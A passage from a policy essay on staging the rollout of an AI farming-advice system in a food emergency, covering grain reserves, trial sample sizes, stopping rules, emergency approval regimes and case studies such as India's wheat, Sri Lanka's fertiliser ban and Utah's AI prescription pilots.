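The broader record of price stabilisation isn't encouraging either. *Food Price Volatility in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Minot, 2014) found that maize prices were more volatile in the African countries whose governments intervened most to stabilise them. Volatile prices may have led governments to intervene, so this doesn't prove that intervention backfired. But the *Market Monitor* (2025) from AMIS, an international market information service that FAO hosts, also concludes that long-term schemes to manage prices have rarely succeeded.

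Most of these objections apply to using stocks to control prices. An emergency reserve can be much smaller, and the government can publish in advance exactly when it will release grain, so traders know what to expect. AMIS itself accepts that temporary measures can moderate price swings during acute disruptions. *Strategic Grain Reserves in Ethiopia* (Rashid and Lemma, 2011) describes a cheap way to run such a reserve. Ethiopia's reserve lends grain to relief agencies immediately, and they repay it when their own shipments arrive.

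Private traders are also unlikely to store enough for a famine. The hungriest people have little money, and traders may fear that the government will cap prices or seize their grain just when it becomes most valuable.

In the invented country, reserves for three regions cost an illustrative $12 million a year once the ministry has bought the grain. They allow a trial expected to save 2,700 lives in a season, at about $4,400 per life before counting the cost of the AI system. That seems well worth paying. Reserves for all ten regions, which would cost $240 million to buy and then $40 million a year, are much harder to justify because the ministry could test the system in fewer regions first.

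### Buffers that depend on the same system

A buffer is useful only if it still works after the AI system has failed. Suppose a ministry has full grain stores but releases grain only when its AI harvest forecast shows a shortage. If the same faulty forecast told farmers to sow too early and also predicts a good harvest, the grain will stay in the stores while people starve. The reserves then count as empty in the calculation, and the expected result of the trial in three regions is again −3,300 lives.

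The connection is often less obvious. An import order may depend on the same satellite images as the farm advice. A model may use mobile phone records to choose which households get cash aid, and the aid may be sent over the same network that carries the forecasts. Even a paper fallback won't help if staff print it each morning from the app that has failed. Paulus and colleagues point to Covantis, a digital platform that large grain traders set up together, as an example of how big companies can act alike. Import contracts with several of these traders may not help if they all process shipments through the same software.

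A reserve can't be fully independent of the AI system, because a country has a limited number of ports, roads and banks, but some shared parts matter more than others. If there is a 20% chance that a fault in the AI also blocks the release of grain, the three-region trial still saves an expected 1,500 lives (2,700 − 60,000 × 0.1 × 0.2). The trial stops being worthwhile at 45%, when the expected number of lives saved falls to zero.

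Before sowing, a ministry can test whether its buffers work without the AI by switching off the system and its data feeds for a few days. Staff would then have to use rain gauges, market prices and village officials' reports to decide whether a region needs help, deliver a small amount of grain and pay a few hundred families. If they can't deliver the grain or make the payments without the AI, the ministry should exclude that buffer when it estimates how many regions' crop losses it could cover.

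## Rolling out in stages and stopping in time

The buffers that would still work without the AI limit how widely a ministry can safely use the system at first. In a staged rollout, the ministry deploys the system in steps and takes each one only after checking the results of the last. Before the first season, it should do the following:

1. Choose first regions with different climates.
2. Cap the share of the national harvest that depends on the system.
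3. Pick a comparison group of villages at random to go without the system for now.
4. Fix a stopping rule, a measured threshold at which it will halt or reverse the rollout.
5. Write down what results would justify each expansion.

It should also publish the stopping rule and the conditions for expansion, because officials will find reasons to change them once results start to come in.

### Where to start, and in how many regions

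If the system fails everywhere at once, the buffers should be able to replace the whole loss:

*share of national harvest exposed* × *worst plausible loss* ≤ *share the buffers can replace*

In the invented ten-region country, the buffers can replace the harvests of three regions, or 30% of the total. If a failure could destroy the whole crop wherever the AI is used, the ministry can start in three regions.

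If a failure could destroy only half the crop, the ministry could start in six. But it would need a physical reason to believe the loss would stop at half, such as enough spare seed and time to sow again, not just good hindcasts.

Real regions differ in size, so the cap should apply to tonnes of food, not the number of regions. It should also count food from farmers elsewhere who use a commercial app built on the same model.

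The ministry learns more from regions with different weather than from neighbouring regions. Three regions with a pairwise correlation of 0.2 provide as much information as about 2.1 independent regions, compared with about 1.2 at a correlation of 0.8. Spreading the first stage across climates also limits the damage from a fault that appears only in floods or only in drought.

A reasonable way to choose the first regions is to leave out those that relief can't reach quickly, group the rest by climate and draw one from each group by lottery. Starting where people are hungriest could save the most lives, but a failure there would also kill the most people, and bad roads may keep relief from arriving in time. Starting in the best-run region could mislead officials, because capable staff can make almost any system look good.

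### How many farms to compare

Comparing the three regions that have the system with the seven that don't is a weak test. With the illustrative figures for regional harvests (a standard deviation of 10% and a correlation of 0.2), this comparison would have only about a 37% chance of detecting a 10-point loss in one season. Comparing villages within the same region is a better test because they have similar weather.

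The number of farms needed in each group is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of farm yields and δ is the smallest loss the ministry wants to detect. The 1.96 sets the significance level, the chance of finding an effect when there is none, at 5%. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a true loss of size δ, at 80%. If the standard deviation is 30 points and the ministry wants to detect a loss of 10 points, it needs about 141 farms with the system and 141 without.

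That assumes every farm's result is independent. Farms in one village share soil, rain and pests, so each additional farm there adds less information. To allow for this, the ministry multiplies *n* by

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

where *m* is the number of farms it surveys per village and *r* is the correlation between yields in the same village. With 20 farms per village and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9. Each group then needs about 410 farms, or 21 villages.

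| Farms surveyed per village | Farms per group | Villages per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 141 | 141 |
| 5 | 198 | 40 |
| 20 | 410 | 21 |
| 50 | 834 | 17 |

Surveying more than 20 farms per village has little extra benefit. If travel is cheap, the ministry should visit more villages and survey fewer farms in each, as the researchers in Telangana did when they surveyed about five households per village.

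Detecting a 5-point loss rather than a 10-point one takes four times the sample, or about 1,640 farms in 82 villages per group. Advice also spreads by phone. If a quarter of the farmers in the comparison villages hear the system's advice from relatives and follow it, a true 10-point loss will look like 7.5 points, and each group will need 37 villages instead of 21. The comparison villages should therefore be some distance from those with the system.

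### When to stop, hold or expand

A trial of a harmful system can fail to find statistically significant harm, and a supplier may report this as "no significant harm". With 410 farms per group, the margin of error is about 7 points in either direction. If farms with the system harvest 5 points less, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 12-point loss to a 2-point gain. No ministry should expand a rollout based on that result, even though the measured loss is not statistically significant.

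The ministry can avoid this problem by setting one threshold for stopping and a stricter one for expanding.

| Measured effect on yields | Decision | Chance if the system really costs 10 points | Chance if it has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of more than 7 points | Stop | 80% | 2.5% |
| Loss of 3 to 7 points | Stay at the same size | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Smaller loss, or a gain | Consider expanding | 2.5% | 80% |

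If a system left farmers 10 points worse off, the stopping rule would fail to halt it one time in five, but the system would qualify for expansion only one time in forty.

If the system ruined whole harvests, the ministry would not need statistics to notice. The harder question is whether the first stage would have brought out such a fault. Let *q* be the chance, before the rollout, that the system has a disastrous fault, and *s* the chance that the first stage would expose it. After a season without trouble, the chance of a fault falls to

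*q*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *qs*)

If *q* is 10% and *s* is 80%, a clean season lowers the chance of a fault to 2.2%, low enough to justify deployment in all ten regions. If *s* is only 30%, the chance falls to 7.2%, which is above the 4.8% break-even. Starting from 10%, a clean season justifies full deployment only if the first stage had at least a 55% chance of exposing the fault.

If a fault appears only in drought, *s* is close to zero in a mild season, so a mild first year without failures leaves the risk of that fault almost unchanged.

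Yields also come too late to save the current crop, so the stopping rule needs earlier measures as well. The thresholds below are illustrative.

| When | What staff measure | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sowing | Late or wrong messages | 5% of messages | Pause until staff fix the cause |
| Three weeks after sowing | Fields where seedlings have died | 10 points more than in comparison villages | Stop the advice and hand out spare seed |
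| Mid-season | Crop growth in satellite images | 10% below comparison villages | Stop the advice and order imports |
| Harvest | Yields | Loss of more than 7 points | Withdraw the system |

Frequent checks catch problems sooner but cause more false alarms. If staff check independent data every week for ten weeks, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Lowering the chance per check to 0.5% reduces the overall chance to about 5%, but staff will then miss more real problems.

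How many false alarms to accept depends on how much harm a pause would do. Stopping a text service after everyone has sown does little harm, so the ministry can do it on weak evidence, but stopping automated planters halfway through the planting window could lose part of the crop.

If the supplier changes the model, the new version should go to the first-stage villages before anyone else, so that the ministry doesn't deploy a system it hasn't tested.

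### Adding regions in random order

In a stepped design, every region eventually gets the system, and a lottery decides the order. The regions still waiting are the comparison group for those that already have it. Health officials in the Gambia introduced the hepatitis B vaccine this way between 1986 and 1990.

Without the lottery, officials would tend to add the best-prepared regions first. Those regions might have had better harvests anyway, and the system would get the credit. A lottery is also easier to defend to a governor whose region has to wait.

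Because more regions get the system each season, a run of improving weather can look like a benefit of the system. Analysts should compare regions within the same season, not just later years with earlier ones. Once the last region joins, there are no regions without the system left to compare, so the ministry should keep a few villages out for one more season.

The lottery should decide the order of the regions but not the dates. If the dates are also fixed in advance, a stepped design slowly deploys the system everywhere, regardless of the results.

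### Farmers who have to wait

The shortage of reserves would force the ministry to limit the first stage to three regions even if it measured nothing, which answers the objection that a comparison group denies help to farmers who need it. If the system works in the invented country, the shortage will still have a terrible result, because 7,000 people whom the system could have saved will die in the seven waiting regions in the first season.

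Leaving out the comparison villages inside those three regions would lead to far fewer deaths. Suppose, again for illustration, that each of the 21 villages has 1,000 people. Together they hold 0.7% of the three regions' 3 million people, so leaving them out would lead to about 21 more deaths if the system works. It would also give the ministry much better evidence for a decision that could save 7,000 more lives a season or lose 140,000.

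The ministry can reduce even that loss for the comparison villages. It can give them the best tested alternative, such as the existing weather forecast, and promise them the system on a fixed date if it passes. It can also hand out cash, but should give both groups the same amount. Otherwise it won't know whether a difference in harvests came from the AI or from farmers spending the cash on fertiliser.

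The objection to making some villages wait becomes much stronger once the evidence is good enough to justify expansion. Prolonging the wait just to get a more precise estimate is then hard to defend. Before that point, nobody knows whether those villages are better or worse off for waiting.

### India's wheat and Sri Lanka's fertiliser

India tested new wheat varieties before adopting them during a food emergency, in one of the fastest changes in the history of farming. In October 1963, about 100 kg of seed for each of four short-stemmed varieties arrived from Mexico, where the American plant breeder Norman Borlaug had developed them. Indian scientists sowed them that November alongside local varieties at five sites in the north. They then tested the new wheats at 155 locations and released two, Lerma Rojo and Sonora 64, in 1965.

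The trials also showed how farmers would have to grow the new wheat. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, early plots were sparse, except for a few where two scientists trained in Mexico had used Mexican methods. Borlaug's critical report then persuaded India to adopt those methods. If the government had simply handed out the seed, many farmers might have had poor crops and blamed the variety.

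In 1966, India imported 18,000 tonnes of seed for more than $2.5 million, the largest seed purchase the world had seen. Yet the new wheat covered only about a million acres the following winter, roughly 3% of the country's wheat land. A hidden weakness in the new wheat would have caused a serious setback but could not have destroyed the national crop.

The 1968 harvest was so large that officials closed schools and cinemas to store grain in them, according to Frontline's *1966*. The harvest was large partly because normal rain returned that year. Frontline also describes Punjab as perhaps the only state then able to benefit fully from the seed, because it had reliable water and a university that had adapted the varieties to local conditions.

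In April 2021, Sri Lanka's government decided to ban synthetic fertilisers and pesticides, partly for health and environmental reasons and partly to save foreign currency. Under earlier policies, the move to organic farming was to be gradual, but the import ban took effect within weeks and applied to the whole country.

At their lowest, fertiliser imports were down 99%. Satellite measurements show that rice yields fell by 32%, although farmers planted about as much land as before. Exports from the growers who depended most on fertiliser fell by 33%. In the northern district of Vavuniya, the annual rice harvest dropped from 101,831 tonnes to 49,218, according to Global Press Journal.

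On 27 August 2021, shortly before farmers sowed the main rice crop, Weerahewa, Senaratne and Babu (2021) warned in *Reforming Fertilizer Import Policies for Sustainable Intensification of Agricultural Systems* that the ban would very likely reduce yields and raise the cost of food imports. *On the feasibility of an agricultural revolution* (2025) found that the organic fertiliser Sri Lanka had or could have produced would not have supplied enough nitrogen in any scenario it examined. The government could probably have done a rough version of that calculation before it imposed the ban, without a field trial.

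It began to reverse the ban in November, after the main crop had been planted. Rice imports rose from 15,770 tonnes in 2020 to 147,091 in 2021, and more than 90% of the 2021 total came in the last two months of the year. The ban was supposed to save foreign currency, but the country had to spend it on this rice, which put extra strain on the reserves people needed when the policy failed.

| | India's new wheat | Sri Lanka's fertiliser ban |
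|---|---|---|
| Before national use | Trials at 5 sites, then 155 | Plans for a gradual shift, which the government abandoned |
| Land in the first large step | About 3% of wheat land | The whole country |
| If it failed | Most wheat land still had other varieties | No region still had normal fertiliser supplies |

The comparison is imperfect because the wheat was a good idea and the ban was a bad one. India might have done just as well without the trials, and staging would not have made the ban work. But if Sri Lanka had tried the ban in one district first, it would have lost perhaps a third of that district's rice and learned by March that the ban didn't work.

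India staged its rollout and still went from the first test plots to a million acres in three years. A ministry in an emergency may not have that long, but it can begin a rollout within the limits of its reserves while the trials continue.

### Utah's AI prescriptions

The US state of Utah is testing AI systems that prescribe medicine, and it loosens doctors' oversight as the number of cases grows. Doctronic's system renews existing prescriptions for common conditions under the terms of the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The Utah Department of Commerce describes a similar pilot by Legion for psychiatric drugs. Nolla Health began issuing new prescriptions for acne creams in October 2026, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

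| Pilot | A doctor approves each case first | A doctor checks each case afterwards | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, renewals | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of cases each month |
| Legion, psychiatric renewals | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random sample each month |
| Nolla, new acne prescriptions | First 100 patients | Next 500 or so | Sample each week |

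A doctor's approval of each prescription in the first stage helps protect patients from the AI's errors, as a grain reserve helps protect people from a failed farming trial. If the doctor notices an error, it harms nobody. In later stages, the doctor may not find a mistake until the patient already has the medicine. That delay is tolerable for an acne cream, which the patient can stop using, but not for a crop, because a farmer can't undo the planting.

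Counting cases works better in medicine than in farming, because each patient is a fairly independent test, while farms in the same monsoon share the same weather. If an AI makes no serious errors across 250 patients, we can be 95% confident that its serious error rate is below 1.2%. With 100 patients, the limit is 3%. Before a food ministry loosens its oversight, it should count the seasons and climates in which the AI has been tested rather than the farms.

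Requiring a certain number of cases also does not set a standard of quality. Doctronic's agreement lists what the company must measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no minimum scores. Legion, by contrast, must exceed 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and 99% on the next 1,000. A system with a long-run agreement rate of 97% would still have about a 13% chance of passing Legion's first test by luck.

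Doctronic would have failed that test. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic's own physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended in the first five months, or 97% if a second physician's approval also counts. Seven months in, the company was still in the first phase, so the staged rollout had not loosened oversight merely because time had passed.

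The physicians also thought that 31% of the AI's refusals were too cautious, and a co-founder said the company could tune the system to approve more. That change may well be an improvement, but it would make the earlier cases weaker evidence of safety, so the state should require the company to restart part of the case count.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for the pilot's immediate suspension, objecting, among other things, that the board had learned of the agreement late. Officials refused, explaining in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That was a good argument at the time, but it will no longer hold once the AI issues renewals before physicians check them.

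The state was slower to measure benefits. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefit, since most benefit measurements were due in later phases. A food ministry should measure benefits from the first season, because a harmless system that helps nobody doesn't justify putting more of the harvest at risk.

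### How staging goes wrong

Some harms appear only once a system is widely used. Punjab's success with the new wheat depended on water, and the state bought 90,000 diesel pump sets and dug a record number of tube wells, according to Frontline. The water table has since fallen across much of Punjab. Test plots could not have revealed this because a few plots use too little water to drain an aquifer.

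A ministry can look for local effects of scale by giving the system to every farmer in some districts and to a third of the farmers in others. If farmers do worse where everyone follows the advice, they are probably competing for the same water, seed or buyers. This comparison won't reveal a national glut, so the ministry may need a middle stage to detect one.

Suppose the invented country has finished its first stage, and there is an illustrative 7% chance of a fault that appears only when at least six regions use the system. The ministry can withdraw the system after one bad season and return to three regions, and by then its reserves are full again.

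| Illustrative plan for the next two seasons | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| Stay at three regions | 6,000 |
| Go to ten at once | 9,010 |
| Go to six, then ten if no fault appears | 10,890 |

The middle stage is the best plan, even though it exceeds what the reserves can cover, because it exposes the fault with less than half the loss of life. If the fault appeared only at eight regions, the ministry would learn nothing about it by stopping at six.

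Results can also arrive too late for the next decision. Sri Lankan farmers finish harvesting the main rice crop by March and start the next one in May, so officials would have about two months to measure yields, analyse them and decide. If they need longer, the expansion should wait for the following season. The ministry can save time by hiring survey teams before the harvest and weighing the crop from small sample plots as soon as it is ripe.

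The pressure to skip a stage will be greatest after a good first season. If the chance of a fault is 10%, at least nine in ten first stages will go well, so most ministries will soon hear that their caution caused needless deaths. A cap such as the adaptive speed limit is useful only if officials keep it in place under that pressure.

Officials can also abuse stages in the other direction, by asking for one more study every year. To prevent both abuses, the ministry could make expansion automatic. If the system meets the published conditions, the next stage starts on the next suitable date; otherwise the rollout stays at its current stage. A minister who wants to depart from this rule would have to publish the reasons.

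Finally, stopping helps only if farmers can go back to what they did before. IWMI, a water research institute, points out that Sri Lanka's farmers couldn't easily return to farming without chemicals because scientists had bred their rice to need plenty of nutrients. Farmers who adopt an AI system could end up in a similar position if they sell their old equipment or stop saving seed that suits the old method.

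The ministry should therefore keep manual irrigation gates, old seed varieties and local advisers in place until the last stage is over. It could also ask a few villages each season to volunteer to farm without the system, and pay them for any loss. If those villages struggle, the ministry can no longer count on being able to withdraw the system, and the next stage needs much stronger evidence.

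## Emergency approval and who bears the risk

Someone has to approve even the first stage of a rollout, usually on evidence that a regulator would normally reject. Medical regulators have the most experience with such approvals, and a food ministry could copy several of their rules.

### Emergency use authorization in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can let doctors use an unapproved product in an emergency by issuing an emergency use authorization (EUA). The health secretary must first declare that an emergency, or the threat of one, justifies this. According to FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017), four conditions then apply:

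1. The threat can cause a serious or life-threatening disease.
2. It is reasonable to believe that the product may be effective.
3. The product's known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks.
4. There is no adequate, approved and available alternative.

"May be effective" is a lower standard than the FDA uses for ordinary approvals. The fourth condition is probably the most useful for a food ministry, because it would make a supplier show why cash, existing forecasts and simpler tools are not enough.

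FDA must make sure, as far as the emergency allows, that recipients know the product's risks, how much about it is still unknown, and that they can refuse it. It also publishes its reasons for each authorization and revocation. An EUA normally lasts as long as the emergency declaration, but after a year FDA must explain in writing what is preventing full approval.

The FDA can issue an emergency use authorization (EUA) within hours or days if it has already reviewed the data. A ministry could similarly invite suppliers to submit their hindcasts before a drought begins. But authorizing products quickly can make approval less informative. Parasidis, Berman and Zettler (2021) counted more than 400 EUAs for Covid-19 products in about thirteen months, based on varying kinds of evidence, so nobody could judge a product from the label alone.

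The law covers medical products, not software that advises farmers, but it has recently been used for livestock drugs. In August 2025, the US health department allowed emergency authorisation of animal drugs against the New World screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat the flesh of live cattle (HHS, 2025). Covington's *HHS Declares FDA May Issue Emergency Use Authorizations for Animal Drugs* (2025) reports that this was the first such declaration for animal drugs since a 2016 law permitted them. APHIS's *FDA Issues Emergency Use Authorization for Over-the-Counter Injectable Drug* (2026) reports that FDA authorised an ivermectin injection for cattle the following February, again because it "may be effective". This sets a precedent for using the standard to protect the food supply, although a rancher can see whether the drug has worked much sooner than a farmer can judge sowing advice.

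### The World Health Organization's framework

The World Health Organization (WHO) wrote stricter rules during the 2014 Ebola epidemic for doctors who want to use an unproven treatment outside a clinical trial. *Emergency use of unproven clinical interventions outside clinical trials* (Mastroleo, Upshur and colleagues, 2022) gives the current version, which has twelve criteria in four groups.

| Group | Criteria |
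|---|---|
| Justification | A public health emergency; no proven treatment; no way to start research immediately; a favourable balance of risks and benefits, with at least laboratory or animal data; no diversion of resources from proven care or research |
| Oversight | Approval by the authorities and an ethics committee; steps to minimise risks; a plan for moving people to research or regular care; fair access if supplies are short |
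| Consent | Individual informed consent; community engagement |
| Evidence | Monitoring, collecting and sharing data |

WHO's rule about research is the biggest difference from the American system. FDA can authorise a product while trials are running or feasible, whereas WHO treats use outside a trial mainly as a temporary measure until research can begin. WHO allows some exceptions, such as for people who live too far from a research centre. Under WHO's rule, a food ministry could rarely release an AI system without a comparison group, because it needs only a list of villages and a lottery to start a trial.

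WHO also requires authorities to limit risks to third parties and doesn't let health workers waive consent, even in an emergency. An EUA requires only that people receive information and can refuse.

The framework covers drugs and biological products, but Mastroleo and colleagues leave mass vaccination to separate guidance because it affects public health so differently. A nationwide AI system is more like mass vaccination than treating one patient, so WHO's criteria are a better guide to the first stage of a rollout than to the last.

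### Hydroxychloroquine in 79 days

In March 2020, the FDA authorised the closely related malaria drugs hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine for Covid-19, then revoked the authorisation 79 days later. FDA (2020) describes the evidence the agency had at each point.

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 March | FDA authorises the drugs on the basis of laboratory tests, a brief report on 100 patients in China and a French study of 20 |
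| 11 April | US infectious disease specialists recommend the drugs only within trials |
| 24 April | FDA warns of heart rhythm problems |
| 14 May | A randomised trial of 150 patients finds that hydroxychloroquine doesn't clear the virus faster |
| 15 May | FDA's pharmacologists conclude that the authorised doses are probably too low to act on the virus |
| 5 June | The RECOVERY trial stops giving patients hydroxychloroquine because it isn't helping |
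| 15 June | FDA revokes the authorization |

FDA had some grounds for the March decision. Doctors had used the drugs for decades and knew their side effects, and many were already giving them to Covid-19 patients. FDA limited the authorization to hospital patients who could not join a trial. But the two patient reports were weak. The French study had no randomised comparison group, and the Chinese report did not specify what it compared the drug with. According to BioCentury's *Asserting its independence, FDA revokes chloroquine authorizations*, President Trump had promoted the drugs nine days before the decision, and critics accused FDA of giving in to him.

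The FDA might have caught one of the errors in March. The pharmacologists rechecked the studies behind the original decision and found that these studies had compared laboratory results with all the drug that builds up in the lungs, when only the part that is free to move between cells was comparable. A ministry could avoid this kind of mistake by asking a second team to redo the supplier's most important calculation before launch, which might take a few days.

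The authorization produced almost no useful evidence. By late May, the national stockpile had sent state and local authorities about 2.4 million courses of treatment, though nobody knew how many had reached hospitals. Doctors were supposed to report how each patient fared, but FDA had outcomes for only 1,763 patients. Almost 32% of these patients had died, and without a comparison group nobody could tell whether the drug had helped or harmed them. In the British trial, 25.7% of patients on hydroxychloroquine died, compared with 23.5% of those without it, which ruled out any meaningful benefit.

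FDA could reverse its decision because researchers elsewhere had kept a comparison group. The law also requires a product to keep meeting the conditions for an EUA, so FDA could withdraw the authorization without proving that the drugs were harmful. Doctors could stop prescribing the drugs immediately, and patients partway through a course could finish it if their doctors thought it necessary.

Even so, the FDA took more than six weeks to revoke the authorization after it first raised safety concerns. A delay that long could outlast a sowing window, which is a good reason to set a stopping rule in advance.

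### Zambia's refusal of food aid

Refusing an unfamiliar product can also do harm. The best-known example is from southern Africa, where more than 15 million people in six countries were at risk of famine in 2002. Zambia's cereal harvest was 33% below its recent average. The United States offered maize that might be genetically modified, and Zambia banned it in August, five months into the crisis. The government confirmed the ban in October after sending scientists abroad to study the question.

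*Foreign Assistance* (2003), a report by the US government's auditor, GAO, puts the rejected maize at 76,000 tonnes, enough to feed 1.5 million people for three months. About 19,000 tonnes of it were already in storage in Zambia.

Zambia's government appealed to the precautionary principle. It worried about health, about farmers planting the grain and spreading its genes to local varieties, and about losing exports. *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops* argues that the European market's strong preference for unmodified food probably influenced African governments' decisions. The concerns about planting and trade were reasonable, because a country can't easily remove genes that have spread through its maize.

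But people were hungry, and three UN agencies and the European Union considered the food unlikely to endanger health. Milling the maize could also have dealt with the main environmental risk, because milled grain can't be planted. Several of Zambia's neighbours accepted modified maize if it was milled, but Zambia refused even milled maize, according to *Progress and Challenges for Implementation of the Common Market*.

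The United States is partly to blame, because it refused to limit its donations to milled maize, citing cost and limited capacity. WFP estimated that milling in South Africa would raise the cost by up to $80 a tonne. At that rate, milling the maize that Zambia rejected would have cost about $6 million, or $4 for each of the 1.5 million people it could have fed. Zambia's refusal of whole grain was defensible, but its refusal of flour is much harder to justify on the evidence available at the time.

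Britain's aid department estimated that without the modified maize, only half of the food needed would reach the hungry, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. By January 2003, WFP had supplied 80,000 tonnes of unmodified food, according to a news report in GMWatch's *GM-free food aid to Zambia* (2003). Over the crisis year, imports and aid together exceeded Zambia's estimated cereal shortage.

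But much of this food came late. Between July and December, WFP delivered less than 40% of the cereals it had planned for Zambia, and the rejected maize would have more than covered the shortfall. In a survey covering August to December, 58% of Zambian households said they had gone a whole day without food. It is unknown how many would have done so even if Zambia had accepted the maize.

There is no reliable count of deaths from the refusal. In surveys of selected districts in Zambia and three other countries that winter, acute malnutrition among young children was generally between 2% and 8%, below the 10–15% that GAO associates with a severe food crisis. The surveys could have missed pockets of starvation. The refusal probably caused a lot of avoidable hunger but far fewer deaths than people had feared.

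Zambia may also have been lucky that its neighbours made a different choice. WFP's head said that if every country in the region had taken Zambia's position, it would have severely hindered the relief effort (Mantell, 2002). The supply of unmodified grain was limited. A ministry that refuses an AI system should check whether its alternative would still be available if other countries refused the system too.

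### What AI laws cover

AI laws are more likely to cover a system that allocates aid than one that advises farmers. The European Union's AI Act has a list of high-risk uses that includes public authorities using AI to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. The list probably covers a model that ranks households for food aid, but it does not include ordinary farm advice. Self-driving tractors fall mainly under vehicle and machinery safety law.

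The Act's rules for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect, but they include an exception for emergencies. For exceptional reasons such as protecting life and health, a national regulator can allow a system for a limited time before its supplier has completed the conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. In urgent cases, civil protection authorities can start using a system and apply for permission afterwards. If the regulator refuses, they have to stop using it at once and discard the results.

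This route is narrower than an EUA because an emergency can shorten the procedure, but the regulator still has to conclude that the system meets the Act's requirements. Discarding the results would also do little for a family that has already missed a food delivery.

Other governments make a similar distinction. South Korea's AI law covers decisions about eligibility for public services but does not list farm advice. A 2025 White House memorandum directed US federal agencies to test AI that controls access to critical government services, but let an agency's chief AI officer waive a requirement in writing if following it would seriously obstruct critical work. India's 2025 AI guidelines are voluntary.

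A ministry that wants to send AI advice to millions of farmers will therefore rarely need approval under an AI law. General laws on negligence and data protection may still apply, but the ministry would have to write its own emergency terms.

### Causing a death and failing to prevent one

In the illustrative ten-region country, deploying the system in every region at a 1% chance of failure would save an expected 8,500 more lives than waiting. But if the system failed, the ministry would have caused the deaths of people who would otherwise have lived. Many people believe this is worse than letting the same number die by doing nothing.

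The philosopher Philippa Foot defended a distinction of this kind. Almost everyone agrees that a surgeon may not kill one patient and use the organs to save five others, although five deaths are worse than one. A plausible explanation is that people have a stronger claim not to be harmed than to be helped. Without that stronger claim, a government could justify sacrificing anyone whenever doing so would save more people.

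James Rachels offered a counterexample to the view that killing is worse than letting die. One man drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Another plans to do the same but finds his cousin already drowning, and just watches. If the second man is no better than the first, the difference between killing and letting die can't matter in itself. Defenders of the distinction reply that the men's terrible motives may obscure a difference that matters in other cases.

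The distinction is also weaker for governments than for individuals. Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argued in 2005 that a government always chooses between policies, so it can't claim to be a bystander. If a ministry bans a useful app, it prevents farmers from getting help. The surgeon also picks a particular victim, whereas a ministry that releases a farm system imposes a small risk on a whole population, most of whom may be safer as a result. People accept vaccination programmes for similar reasons, even though vaccines occasionally kill.

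A ministry can include this disagreement in its calculation by giving each death it causes a weight of *w*, compared with 1 for a death it fails to prevent. The break-even failure probability between full deployment and deployment in three regions becomes

1 / (1 + 20*w*)

| Illustrative weight on a death the ministry causes | Break-even failure probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% |
| 2 | 2.4% |
| 10 | 0.5% |

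It seems reasonable to weigh causing a death somewhat more heavily than failing to prevent one, partly because people need to be able to trust official advice. Weighing it ten times as heavily would mean letting almost ten people die to avoid causing one death, which is hard to defend for a public body with a duty to prevent famine.

While the reserves are full, a failure in the three-region trial would not cause any deaths, so the weight makes no difference to the trial. People who disagree about the ethics can therefore still agree on a trial that the reserves fully cover.

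### Consent to a risk that everyone shares

A farmer can agree to risk one crop. But if bad advice causes a national shortage, people who never received it will pay more for food or go hungry. Landless labourers are especially exposed, since they buy most of their food and gain little from better sowing dates. They are also unlikely to have much influence over the ministry. It seems unfair to make them bear a risk mainly for other people's benefit without asking them.

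Nobody has agreed to the risks of deploying the AI system or to the risks of waiting. If everyone who eats had to consent, any one person could veto deployment and, by the same logic, the delay. Governments already impose shared risks when they build dams or permit pesticides, and they do so through public decisions by accountable officials, without requiring everyone's consent.

This is a good answer to the demand for unanimity, but it doesn't let a minister impose whatever risks they choose. People who can't refuse a risk have a stronger claim to protection from it. Full reserves would protect food buyers during the three-region trial, so the consent of the farmers who use the system would be nearly enough. Any wider deployment would risk lives the ministry couldn't save, so it should require a vote in parliament.

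Farmers can consent to a risk only if they can refuse it. If the ministry sends a forecast by text message, it could tell farmers that the forecast is new and untested in severe drought, and that they are free to ignore it. A single farmer can't opt out of an automated canal that serves the whole village, so the village would have to decide together, preferably while it still has its manual gates.

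### Who pays when advice fails

There is a strong case for making the supplier pay for losses the system causes. The supplier knows most about the system's weaknesses, and it will test more carefully if mistakes cost it money. If farmers bear the losses instead, the poorest people in the arrangement pay for the company's mistakes.

But suppliers may not offer their systems in an emergency if one failure could ruin them. Suppose a region of the invented country has 200,000 hectares of maize, which normally yields two tonnes per hectare and sells for $300 a tonne. Losing the whole crop would cost $120 million, or $360 million across three regions. A common-mode failure would also bring every claim in the same season, so even an insurer might not be able to pay.

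Governments faced the same problem with emergency medicines. US law shields their makers from most lawsuits, but not those over wilful misconduct, and gives injured people a separate compensation fund. This protection encourages companies to supply products quickly, but the fund has paid only a small share of Covid-19 claims. A better model may be the no-fault scheme that covered Covid-19 vaccines supplied to poorer countries through COVAX, the international vaccine-sharing programme. It allowed people with serious injuries to receive money without suing.

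Public weather services don't usually compensate farmers for wrong forecasts. If they had to pay every time an unlikely event happened, they might stop forecasting or make their forecasts too vague to use. A compensation scheme should therefore cover losses caused by a faulty system, not losses caused by bad luck.

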